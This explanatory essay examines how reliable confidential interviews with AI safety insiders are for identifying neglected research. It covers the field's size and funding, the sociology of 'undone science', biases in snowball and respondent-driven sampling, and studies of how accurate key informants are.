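# How reliable insider interviews are for judging what AI safety research is missing

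## What it means to say research is missing

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment research, which aims to make those systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how a model arrives at its output (interpretability), protecting models from theft and misuse, and working out rules for companies and governments. People who fund or plan this research often ask its senior figures, in confidence, what the field is neglecting. Social scientists use the term "key informant" for someone interviewed about a whole field and not only their own work.

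### The field and its money

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of the AI safety research. So do nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a news article on how the field organises itself, describes a gradual shift away from universities, which have less money and computing power than the companies and work more slowly than the nonprofits.

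The field is small. Rough counts for 2025, based on staff pages and a fair amount of guessing, come to about 600 full-time workers in technical roles and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical roles. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Much of the difference probably comes from who is counted, since an engineer who spends one day a week on safety could be included or left out.

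Outside the companies, most of the money comes from a handful of philanthropic funders. Manifund’s *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen, with best guesses at their giving. These are the five largest for which it has figures for both years:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
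| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| All thirteen together | about $570m | about $1.85bn |

The totals count some money twice, because funders also give through one another, and two of the thirteen funders have no figure for 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 sum, so its staff's opinions about what research is missing are unusually influential. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. No other funder on the list gave half as much in all of 2025. Established nonprofits tend to draw on several funders. For example, the research group FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*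 (2026).

Some funding also combines public and company money. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The table leaves out what these companies spend on their own safety teams.

### Why anyone asks insiders

Much of what AI safety researchers know and think isn't in the literature, so a funder can't learn it just by reading. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, started from the observation that many ideas in the field "are not written down anywhere" and circulate over lunch at companies and shared offices.

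Some safety researchers don't publish in the usual machine learning venues, partly out of habit. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that those outside universities give him three reasons: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write that kind of paper, and they are too busy. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, also told Transformer that a person who expects human-level AI within two years may regard writing papers as standing around.

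OpenAI and DeepMind also tightened control over what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, mostly to check how the work would look, and that the process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is one anonymous person's account, and Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he doubted the same would hold now. If the account is even roughly right, published papers give a distorted picture of the research portfolio, meaning the directions the field is pursuing and the people and money on each.

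### A fact and a judgement

Someone who says research on X is missing is making a factual claim about how much work on X exists (how many people, how much money, what results) and a judgement about how much there should be. That judgement depends on how likely and how bad they think the harm is, whether research could reduce it, and what the researchers would otherwise be doing.

Two informants can disagree about whether a problem is neglected for different reasons. They may agree that ten people work on it but disagree about whether that is enough. Or they may agree that it deserves fifty people but disagree about how many it already has, because one of them has never heard of a team in another city. An interviewer who writes down only "X is neglected" cannot tell these disagreements apart. Informants may also interpret the same question differently. In *Survey of AI safety leaders*, a February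 2026 poll, respondents' comments show that they took the phrase "permanent human disempowerment" to mean different things.

The factual half is harder to settle than it sounds, because nobody keeps good records of it. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven’t seen* (2026) reports an unsuccessful search for a tracker of how many people work on each approach and how much of their time it takes. The closest thing to one is the Shallow Review, a catalogue of technical research agendas.

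Even funding is hard to measure. Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Its public grants database shows $324 million for its main AI fund, and Manifund reaches $409 million by adding a second fund that covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Each figure is defensible, yet the largest exceeds the smallest by about a quarter. An informant's estimate of a topic's size could be off by that much and still be reasonable.

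The judgement that research is missing can't be checked against any record, even in principle. An interviewer can only ask for the reasons behind it and assess whether they are sound.

### Five kinds of gap

A gap is worthwhile research that nobody is doing or that the field does too little of. When insiders report a gap, they may mean any of five things: nobody works on the problem; too few people do; the work exists but nobody has published it; someone tried it, dropped it and left no record; or nobody has thought of it. A funder would respond differently to each, and insiders are much better placed to know about some than others.

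An informant who says "nobody works on it" can be proved wrong by a single team they have never met. Funders can make this claim more reliably than most researchers because they see proposals from across the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies, to look for security failures such as a model escaping its test environment. The offer suggests that the fund believes nobody is running such inspections, since it would have little reason to offer a prize for starting something that already exists. Coefficient Giving also considers it part of its job to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. But funders see little of the work done inside companies.

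When too few people work on a problem, an insider in that area can often name most of them. It is much harder for the insider to tell whether the number is low compared with other areas. Corrigibility, the study of AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, is an example. Manifund records that a fund for this research awarded $132,000 in its first round, to eight of more than 100 applicants. These figures alone don't show whether good researchers went without money or most of the proposals were weak, though a corrigibility researcher would probably favour the first explanation.

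Research can seem to be missing when it is only unpublished. Suppose a company has tested whether its models behave better when they can tell they are being tested, and has kept the results to itself. Its staff may not be free to mention the work, and researchers elsewhere will report in good faith that nobody has done it. This may be more common when the results are bad news. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a “much, much lower bar” for claims about AI’s promise than for discussion of its downsides. Paying another team to repeat the tests would waste money, which pushing the company to publish might avoid.

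Interviews are most useful for learning about work that someone tried and dropped, since often only the people who tried it know. A team might spend two months training a model to flag its own errors, get nowhere and move on. Two years later, several informants might name the same idea as an obvious gap. It may be one, if the team ran out of computing power, or it may be a dead end that each newcomer has to discover again. Small teams have little reason to announce that they have dropped a project, but large organisations sometimes do. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's computations step by step.

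Informants cannot report a gap that nobody has thought of, so even interviewing every researcher in the field would not uncover it. Daniel Filan, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, recalled that not long ago many people expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Someone interviewed then would have had little reason to ask for research on jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules.

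### Undone science

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that some group wants but nobody has carried out. David Hess, a sociologist of science, set out the idea in detail in a 1998 conference paper that he never published, as he notes in *General Science and Technology Studies*. The usual definition, from *Undone Science* by Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), is areas of research left “unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored” that social movements or civil society organisations often consider worth more work. Hess applies the idea to movements that try to change whole industries in a later book, also called *Undone Science*.

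Research can be missing for mundane reasons, such as promising no profit or costing too much. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the example of rare diseases, which medical research long neglected until patient associations pressed the case. Power also plays a role, since the people who set funding priorities tend to share the assumptions and interests of established groups. Undone science can also exist alongside many finished studies, so a large number of papers with “safety” in the title doesn't rule out a gap. *Symposium*, an article on reproductive medicine, observes that where research on a technology's risks is absent, there is often far more industry-funded research supporting its safety.

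The most useful finding in Frickel and colleagues for planning interviews is that the list of missing research depends on whom one asks. In a dispute over industrial chemicals around the Great Lakes, regulators and the chemical industry wanted to test chlorine compounds one at a time, while Greenpeace and a US–Canadian advisory commission wanted to treat them as a class and develop alternatives. In more than 45 interviews at a British breast cancer charity, Sahra Gibbon found very few women who saw their role as influencing what the scientists studied. A marginal group of campaigners considered research on environmental causes of the disease to be undone science, but most of the movement thought it wasn't worth pursuing. Insiders can therefore sincerely agree on what is missing and still leave out something that outsiders find obvious.

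In the chemicals case, critics argued that testing many thousands of compounds one by one was impossible, so calling for more such tests only hid the problem. An informant may likewise list research that no amount of money would get done.

The strongest support for interviewing comes from Joanna Kempner's part of the same article. In 2002 and 2003, she and her colleagues held 41 in-depth telephone interviews with researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided because it was taboo or politically sensitive. Formal rules explained only some of this avoidance. More often, researchers had seen a colleague get into trouble and decided for themselves what to avoid. Many of those who worked with animals said they had censored themselves. A search of publications would have found none of this. But Kempner's team chose its fields to show the range of such experiences, not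 how common they were, so the interviews show why research goes undone but not how much.

The sociologist Matthias Gross offers terms that fit the five kinds of gap. “Nonknowledge” is the known unknowns that people consider worth pursuing, “negative knowledge” is what they consider dangerous or not worth having, and “nescience” is the unknown unknowns. A campaigner and a laboratory head can agree that a study is missing, yet the campaigner may see it as nonknowledge and the laboratory head as negative knowledge. Hess, in *Undone science and social movements* (2015), places undone science among the known unknowns, so the concept excludes gaps nobody has thought of. Three of the four cases in Frickel and colleagues concern health and the environment, and they leave open how far their findings apply to other fields, so applying them to AI safety means arguing by analogy.

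### Judging a study, and the methods on offer

A study is reliable if repeating it would give the same answer, and valid if that answer is true of what the study is meant to measure. *Big Picture AI Safety* acknowledges problems with both reliability and validity. Its questions changed gradually during the interviews, which makes the study harder to repeat. Its interviewees also understood the questions differently, so two answers under one heading may not answer the same question.

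High reliability can make interviews look trustworthy even when their validity is low. Many AI safety researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where they share offices, funders and friends. If thirty of them were interviewed twice, much the same topics would probably come up, whether or not those topics are neglected. A researcher can check the factual part of a claimed gap against counts of people, money and papers, but can only test the judgement by examining the arguments or waiting to see what happens.

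Researchers commonly use four methods. In an interview study, a researcher talks at length with a fairly small number of people, working from a list of questions but free to ask why. This brings out reasons and unwritten knowledge, but the results depend heavily on whom the researcher picked. A survey puts fixed questions to many people, ideally drawn from a list of everyone eligible (a sampling frame). It can show how common an opinion is, but the researcher can't follow up on puzzling answers. In a Delphi panel, members give anonymous judgements in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. It suits ranking because members can change their minds without knowing whose opinion they are moving towards. A bibliometric study counts publications and traces the links between them, such as citations and shared authors. It doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but it misses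 anything unpublished.

In an interview study of research gaps, the researcher chooses people, interviews them, counts which topics they raise, ranks the topics, and then checks the result against other evidence. To make that check possible, the researcher has to get specific answers during the interviews. “Interpretability is neglected” is too vague to check, but if an interviewee says “Fewer than five people work on this, and I think it needs thirty,” the researcher can verify the first number and debate the second.

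## Choosing whom to interview

A researcher can only learn about gaps that the interviewees know of, so the choice of interviewees limits the findings. Researchers usually find people by drawing names from a list, picking them deliberately (purposive sampling), or asking each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling).

### Lists, deliberate choices and referrals

A researcher with a list of everyone eligible can draw names at random, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Nobody has a complete list of AI safety researchers, but the field has only about 1,100 full-time workers, so a researcher could quickly assemble a decent one from staff pages, grant databases and the author lines of papers. But author lines leave out company researchers who don't publish, staff pages leave out people who work independently, and grant databases leave out anyone whose employer pays for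 the work. People on the list may also not agree to an interview. For one study, the think tank RAND and the AI security company Irregular sent 30 invitations and got 5 interviews.

In a purposive sample, the researcher picks people for what they know or which camp they belong to, for example two funders, four company researchers, three academics and someone who has left the field. This guarantees a place for small groups, which a random draw doesn't. If a group makes up 5% of the field, a random sample of 17 people will miss it 42% of the time (0.95 to the power of 17). But nobody can work out from a purposive sample how common an opinion is, and the researcher can't reserve a place for a camp they have never heard of.

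Snowball sampling is popular partly because people answer emails that mention a colleague. Kirchherr and Charles (2018), in *Enhancing the sample diversity of snowball samples*, measured how much referrals help. They interviewed people on all sides of disputes over large dams in Southeast Asia, and afterwards traced 211 approaches that led to 81 interviews. Cold calls and emails produced an interview 25% of the time, and referrals 62%. Kirchherr and Charles may have forgotten some cold approaches that failed, in which case the real difference is larger.

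Referrals also reach people who aren't on any list. Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, calls a population hidden when it has no sampling frame and admitting membership could be dangerous. Most AI safety researchers aren't hidden in this sense, since their names are on public websites. But an employee who thinks their company is neglecting a risk may have good reason to keep quiet, and perhaps only former colleagues know who spent two months on an idea and dropped it. Referrals are a sensible way to find such people, but a list would give a less distorted sample of "leading alignment researchers".

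### Why referrals favour the well connected

Thirty people could name someone who has 30 contacts in the field, but only five could name someone who has five. Suppose that contacts are mutual and that every contact is equally likely to lead to a nomination. A person's chance of being the nominee is then proportional to k, the number of contacts they have. Averaging k over nominees means counting each person k times, which gives:

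expected contacts of a nominee = (mean of k²) ÷ (mean of k)

Take a field of 100 people, of whom 80 have 5 contacts and 20 have 30.

- The mean of k is (80 × 5 + 20 × 30) ÷ 100 = 10.
- The mean of k² is (80 × 25 + 20 × 900) ÷ 100 = 200.
- A nominee therefore has 200 ÷ 10 = 20 contacts on average, twice as many as a typical member of the field.

The 20 well-connected people have 600 of the 1,000 contacts, so they get 60% of the nominations but are only 20% of the field. Averaged over all nominations, a nominee has 20 contacts, which equals the field's mean plus its variance divided by the mean (10 + 100 ÷ 10). The distortion therefore disappears only if everyone has the same number of contacts.

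Contacts are seldom spread evenly across a real network. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics in respondent driven sampling* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 53 samples with 36,547 participants, including migrants and sex workers, and found that the number of contacts per person was severely skewed. The same is probably true in AI safety, since a grantmaker who reads hundreds of proposals will know far more researchers than a doctoral student who is the only safety researcher in their city.

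Referrals skew the results only if well-connected people give different answers from everyone else. Suppose half of the 20 well-connected people think a topic is neglected, but only 10% of the other 80 do. Then 18% of the whole field thinks so. Among nominees, 60% of whom are well-connected, the figure is 34% (60% × 50% plus 40% × 10%), so relying on referrals would nearly double the topic's apparent support.

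A researcher who knows how many contacts (k) each interviewee has can correct for this by weighting each answer by 1/k. Among 100 nominees, the 60 well-connected ones would have a total weight of 60 ÷ 30 = 2 and the other 40 a total weight of 40 ÷ 5 = 8. This returns the well-connected group to a fifth of the total and support for the topic to 18%. But people are bad at counting their contacts. Avery and colleagues found the reported numbers imprecise for anyone with more than about 15, which would include most senior researchers.

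Well-connected informants are more likely to know which teams exist, so a researcher might trust them more on how many people work on a topic than on whether that number is enough.

### How slowly a chain leaves its starting group

People mostly know people like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Suppose a field is split evenly between company and university researchers, and each interviewee names the next. If a share s of referrals are to someone in the referrer's own group, the chance that the nth referral leads to someone in the first interviewee's group is ½ + ½(2s − 1)ⁿ. Without homophily, that chance would be ½.

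| Nominations that stay inside the group | After 1 referral | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% | 91% | 83% | 72% |

The sample as a whole is more lopsided than its last referral, because the researcher keeps the early interviews. If 90% of nominations stay inside the group, then on average 84% of a sample made up of a starting person and four referrals would come from the starting group. Judging by the table, persuading interviewees to name people outside their own circle would be an easy improvement and would do more good than extending the chain. With 70% of nominations staying inside, two referrals bring a chain about as close to balance as eight do at 90%.

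Kirchherr and Charles found this pull in their own data. One of the two researchers whose contacts started the referral chains had a background in the private sector, and 47% of the interviews that grew from those contacts were with the private sector. The other was closest to local campaign groups, and 57% of the interviews that grew from that researcher's contacts were with such groups. Interviews that began with cold approaches showed no marked tilt. More than 60% of all the interviews were with starting contacts or people one referral away.

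Longer referral chains helped less than one might expect. Dam-building companies were the hardest group to reach, and seven of the nine interviews with them came from the starting contacts or the first round of referrals, while none came from the third round or later. However, a sixth-round interviewee did bring up the construction of small dams, which earlier interviewees had not covered in detail.

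Short referral chains are most misleading about the traits that distinguish the people who started them. Kim, Gile and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing snowball sampling and RDS*, simulated a cheap survey method that the World Health Organization and UNAIDS are developing, which starts with users of health services and follows referrals for at most two rounds. They used records of 1,305 men who have sex with men in Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia, and ran each simulation 1,000 times. When the chains started with men who had received condoms from a clinic or outreach service, they could not reach 2% of the men in the Romanian data and 23% in the Slovak data. The samples were usually wrong about anything linked to using health services, such as getting tested for infections, and more accurate about unrelated characteristics. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the records themselves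 came from referrals, not from a full map of the network.

By analogy, a study of AI safety that starts with one funder's grantees and follows two rounds of referrals would be least reliable on the topics that funder neglects, which are probably the ones a second funder most wants to hear about.

### Respondent-driven sampling

Heckathorn invented respondent-driven sampling to remove these biases. A researcher picks a few starting participants, or seeds, and gives each a few coupons (usually three) to hand to others in the group. Anyone who brings a coupon can take part and gets coupons to pass on. Participants earn a small reward for the interview and another for each person they recruit. The limit on coupons stops a few popular people from filling the sample and makes the recruitment chains longer. Participants also say how many members of the group they know, so the researcher can apply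 the 1/k weights.

The 1997 paper gave a mathematical argument that the final mix of participants doesn't depend on the seeds, and reported surveys of 277 drug injectors in Connecticut. According to *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling*, Heckathorn held that the seeds' influence is gone after about four rounds. In the table above, four rounds is about right if 70% of nominations stay inside the group, but far too few if 90% do.

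The method spread quickly in public health, and by 2010 researchers had used it in more than 120 studies. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, then tested it on 85 real networks whose members' characteristics were already on record. One was a network of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers or drug users, and the others were friendship networks in 84 American schools. They simulated 10,000 samples of 500 people on each network, starting each sample from ten seeds. They assumed ideal conditions, in which participants recruited at random from their contacts, nobody refused, and everyone reported their number of contacts correctly.

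Averaged over many samples, the estimates were almost exactly right. But a real study has only one sample, and estimates from single samples varied widely. Their variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of estimates from a simple random sample of the same size. When the variance is 10 times as large, 500 recruits give an estimate only as precise as one from 50 people drawn at random. The method's 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but they contained it about 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools.

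The weights made little difference for most characteristics, because most were almost unrelated to how many contacts a person had. They helped noticeably with three (dealing drugs, sex work and unemployment), whose correlation with the number of contacts was between 0.25 and 0.31. So a researcher who can't weight the answers should at least check whether the best-connected interviewees answer differently from the rest.

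A larger sample may not solve the problem. According to *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2016), once the separation between groups passes a critical threshold, doubling the sample no longer halves the variance. The separation can also be unrelated to the question. In an example from Goel and Salganik (2009), a bottleneck between racial groups can distort an estimate of how many members are women. In AI safety, a divide between London and the Bay Area could skew a count of opinions about interpretability.

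A field test in Uganda found different faults. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) tested the method in 25 villages where an existing health study already had data on all 2,402 male heads of household. They recruited 927 men from 10 seeds in 54 days, offering soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar. Four of the seeds accounted for 77% of recruitment. As expected with referrals, the men they reached knew more household heads than average (12.1 against 9.2).

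The sample matched the population well on most counts, but not all. Men under 30 made up 22% of household heads but 14% of the sample, and the highest socioeconomic group made up 26% of household heads but 18% of the sample. The statistical corrections mostly failed to help. Depending on the correction method and sample size, only 31–37% of the corrected estimates were closer to the truth than the raw figures, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 50–74% of the time. McCreesh and colleagues concluded that the sampling method is a form of convenience sampling, though possibly a better one than the alternatives. They also considered their villages close to a best case, since heads of household have no reason to hide.

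Their follow-up interviews suggested why the sample had gone wrong. Older men didn't think of young unmarried men as heads of household, so they didn't pass coupons to them, and a bar of soap was less of an incentive for richer men. Weighting by number of contacts can't fix either problem. The first could also arise in AI safety, where interviewees asked for "people who work on AI safety" may leave out a security engineer or a labour economist whose work fits the researcher's definition but not theirs.

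Nobody could run respondent-driven sampling properly with 20 interviews, and a small payment is unlikely to sway a senior researcher at an AI company. The tests are still useful as a warning about ordinary snowball samples, which lack the safeguards of respondent-driven sampling. In the school networks, the variance was typically about six times that of random sampling. If the same ratio held for 17 interviews found through referrals, they would give about as precise an estimate of how common an opinion is as interviews with three people chosen at random. This is only a rough guide, because Goel and Salganik measured the ratio in samples of 500.

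### Seventeen interviews and nobody from MIRI

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed a purposive sample of 17 people, chosen for diversity of opinion and background, for seniority, and for being easy to track down. They included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a grantmaker and a law professor. McLean also approached several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much to found the field, but none was available, leaving a gap in the sample.

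The interviews record what a set of insiders thought in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some additions, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Six chose mechanistic interpretability when asked which research would reduce existential risk the most, though two others spoke against it. Four were excited about black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and four wanted more work to support AI governance. McLean warned that such counts are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview.

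Respondents mostly cited MIRI as an example of what the field had done wrong. Nine thought AI safety had leaned too heavily on abstract arguments, especially those of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Two said MIRI's research relied too much on idealised models of agents. Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought researchers like those at MIRI had been too secretive about their results. Only Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended MIRI, pointing out that when it did most of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

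Two interviews with MIRI staff would hardly have changed the totals. If both had rejected the complaint about abstract arguments, nine critics out of 17 would have become nine out of 19. Their absence mattered more because of the information they could have provided. One argument against MIRI's secrecy was that MIRI would have been tempted to share impressive results, so keeping them private suggested that they weren't very good. Only someone who had seen the unpublished work could say whether that was true, and they might also have known of "gaps" that MIRI had already explored. McLean called the absence especially problematic, and disclosed both it and the failed approaches to MIRI staff. Without that disclosure, a reader might have mistaken the criticism for a consensus.

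McLean also noted that everyone invited already believed, at least to some extent, that AI poses an existential risk. Eight of the 17 nonetheless called the field too insular, and two of those eight thought it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and the concentration of power. Researchers in the two fields seldom write papers together, so these interviewees would probably have referred few AI ethicists. From this sample, a reader could learn that insiders worry about insularity, but not much about what research outsiders would have considered missing.

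### A panel and a poll that disagreed

In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, surveyed two groups on nearly the same statements. A panel of 14 named researchers answered privately on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML then added one statement and put the full set to readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They cast 1,444 votes on the 15 statements, an average of just under 100 each.

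The two samples differed most over whether, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI is more important than work on x-risks. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example among animals or digital minds, and x-risks are risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. CaML explained that the statement was about where the next dollar would do the most good. The panel leaned towards agreement (+1.2) and the community towards disagreement (−1.2). A funder who had consulted only the panel might have concluded that the field wants more s-risk research, the opposite of what the community poll suggested.

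Howie Lempel, who commented on the results, thought the panel's make-up explained a lot. By Lempel's count, about five of the 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually focused on suffering, which adds up to half the panel. Lempel doubted that anyone would estimate the share among core alignment researchers at close to 50%. CaML mentioned the issue in a list of caveats at the end, but Lempel thought it should be more prominent. The invitation to the public poll had described the panel only as "alignment researchers".

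CaML replied that the criticism was fair and that it could make the panel's focus clear at the top. Just before listing the names, the results now describe most of the panel as focused on s-risks. CaML also defended its choice, arguing that people who have thought deeply about a subject are useful for anchoring a poll. That is a good reason to ask them for arguments, but it doesn't justify treating their average answer as the opinion of the field.

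The mix of panellists can change whether the average is positive or negative. As a made-up example, suppose the seven panellists focused on suffering averaged +3 and the other seven −0.6, which gives the panel's +1.2. If people like the first seven made up 10% of the field, the field's average would be −0.24. The real panel's answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, the standard error of their average would be about 0.9, so +1.2 would be hard to distinguish from an even split.

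The public poll isn't a reliable benchmark either. People chose whether to vote and could only vote on the EA Forum, although CaML also advertised the poll elsewhere. The disagreement shows that at least one of the samples, and possibly both, misrepresents the field on this question. The evidence is somewhat stronger where the samples agree. Both groups disagreed that s-risk research was on track, and only 3 of 73 voters in the public poll thought it was. But they may have agreed because of a shared bias, since both groups were probably more interested in suffering risks than the average alignment researcher.

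The most divisive statement in the public poll was that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML suspected that people who agreed were comparing the attention non-human suffering gets with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed were comparing it with what the general public cares about. A better sample of voters would change the balance between these readings but wouldn't show which one each voter had in mind.

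### Building a better sample

Since referral chains tend to stay within the starting person's circle, a researcher should start several chains from people with few ties to each other. For 20 interviews, that might mean five starting people who share no employer, main funder or recent co-author, with at most four interviews per chain, including the starting person. The cap matters because some chains grow much faster than others, as the four Ugandan seeds did. At least one starting person should be a stranger contacted from a list, so that not every chain depends on the researcher's own friends. The researcher can also ask interviewees a narrower question than "Who else should I talk to?", such as "Who would disagree with you about this, and works somewhere else?"

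Separate chains also allow a rough check on the result. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2012) proposes comparing chains from different seeds, since chains that settle on very different answers probably have a bottleneck between them. Four interviews per chain are too few for a statistical test to help much. But if a topic comes up in every chain that started at a company and in none that started elsewhere, the researcher should report that split instead of one combined count.

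The researcher should reserve some interviews for known critics and for any group that interviewees keep criticising. If McLean had held back two interviews until the complaints about MIRI were clear, there might have been time to try former staff or sympathetic outsiders once the current staff proved unavailable. At least one interview should go to someone who thinks the field's main worries are mistaken. The researcher should report the reserved interviews separately when giving percentages, because reserving them gives small groups more weight than their numbers justify, which is how CaML's panel became misleading.

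Persistence helps up to a point. Kirchherr and Charles sent a single reminder to 28 people who hadn't replied, usually after a week, and got 10 more interviews, all with people in management positions. They sent another seven people three reminders each and got none. Meeting in person may also be worth the travel, since seven of their nine interviews with dam builders came from earlier face-to-face conversations and none came from a telephone interview.

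Finally, the researcher should publish a record of refusals showing, for each type of organisation, how they found people, how many they approached, and how many agreed, declined or never answered. Totals without names are enough and avoid embarrassing anyone. *Respondent Driven Sampling* (McCreesh, Copas and colleagues, 2013) showed that information about people who were never interviewed can improve estimates. Recruiters in the Ugandan study had described the men to whom they offered coupons, including those who never came for an interview. Reweighting the sample with these descriptions cut the error in its estimates of socioeconomic status by 38%, but barely improved those for age.

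Even without reweighting, readers can work out how wrong a count could be if they know how many people the researcher approached. Suppose 12 of 20 interviewees (60%) say that a topic is neglected. If the researcher approached 40 people to get those 20 interviews, the share among all 40 could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who didn't take part would have disagreed, to 80%, if they would all have agreed.

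## What insiders report accurately, and what confidentiality changes

A well-chosen informant who wants to help can still be wrong. Anthropologists depend heavily on informants, and since the 1970s some have checked what informants say against surveys, records and direct observation. Hardly any of these checks involved scientists, so they apply to AI safety only by analogy. But the results are fairly consistent about which questions people answer well.

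### What town leaders knew

John Poggie's *Toward Quality Control in Key Informant Data* (1972) compared informants' answers about seven Mexican communities with a household survey. Each community had one informant, typically a mayor, a judge or the official in charge of communal land. A correlation of 1 between the two sources would mean that the informants' answers tracked the survey perfectly from town to town, and 0 would mean that they didn't track it at all.

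| Question | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|
| How many local men work in the nearby industrial city | 0.90 |
| Share of houses made of adobe | 0.71 |
| Share of households with a radio | 0.52 |
| Share of people who regularly eat eggs | 0.33 |
| Share who would like to live in the industrial city | 0.23 |
| Share who eat bread every day | 0.14 |
| Share who sleep in beds | 0.05 |

A mayor can see adobe walls from the street and probably knows who has a factory job, but would have to go into people's bedrooms to learn who owns a bed. The exact figures deserve little weight because, with seven towns, chance could easily produce a correlation below about 0.75, and a low correlation may only mean that the towns hardly differed.

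Other researchers found much the same pattern. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviewed dozens of checks on informants, including another in rural Mexico. Community leaders there agreed, correctly, about public facts such as when the town got electricity, but agreed very little about what percentage of people usually ate eggs. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found key informants most reliable on public buildings, local institutions and the farming calendar. These informants agreed much less about how people regarded farmers with fish ponds, or what share of adults worked as day labourers.

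In AI safety, the equivalent of the electricity question is whether a company has a team working on a problem, who leads it and when it started. The equivalent of the egg question is what share of researchers take the problem seriously.

Informants can sometimes judge other people's states of mind, though. The psychologist Donald Campbell asked three informants to rank ten submarine crews by morale. The informants did not serve on the submarines, but their rankings correlated 0.9 with those from anonymous ballots the crews filled out. It probably helped that the informants only had to put the crews in order and that they knew something about all ten. A grantmaker who reads proposals from across the field may likewise be able to say which of ten topics is most crowded without knowing how many people work on any of them.

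### Memory fills in what usually happens

Bernard, Killworth and Lee Sailer ran seven experiments that suggest people can be unreliable even about their own lives. They compared people's reports of whom they had talked to with logs or observations of the conversations, in groups that included ham radio operators, office workers, members of a student fraternity and users of an early email network. In one experiment, 25 deaf people who communicated by teletype ranked their contacts and then logged their messages for three weeks. The person they contacted most was among the four they had ranked highest only 52% of the time. Across the experiments, people could recall or predict less than half of their communications. Those who routinely kept records, like the radio operators, did no better.

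Bernard and colleagues surveyed research on topics from childcare to crime and concluded that about half of what informants report is "probably incorrect in some way". This often-quoted figure is a rough impression from very different studies, and it counts small errors along with large ones. It concerns memory for past behaviour, so it doesn't imply that half of all claims about research gaps are wrong.

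The direction of people's errors is more useful to an interviewer than their number. When British civil servants were asked about their sick leave over four and a half months, 94% of the 205 who had taken none reported this correctly, but only 32% of the 228 who had taken some gave the right figure. It is easy to be right about a rare event by assuming it didn't happen. Errors can also be flattering. Among 736 Americans who had neither registered nor voted in the 1976 presidential election, 29% said they had voted, while only 2% of actual voters said they hadn't. People also exaggerate their own part in shared work. When psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives in 1979 what share of various household tasks each did, the two shares typically added up to more than 100%. So if two research teams each claim most of the credit for a method, both may be sincere.

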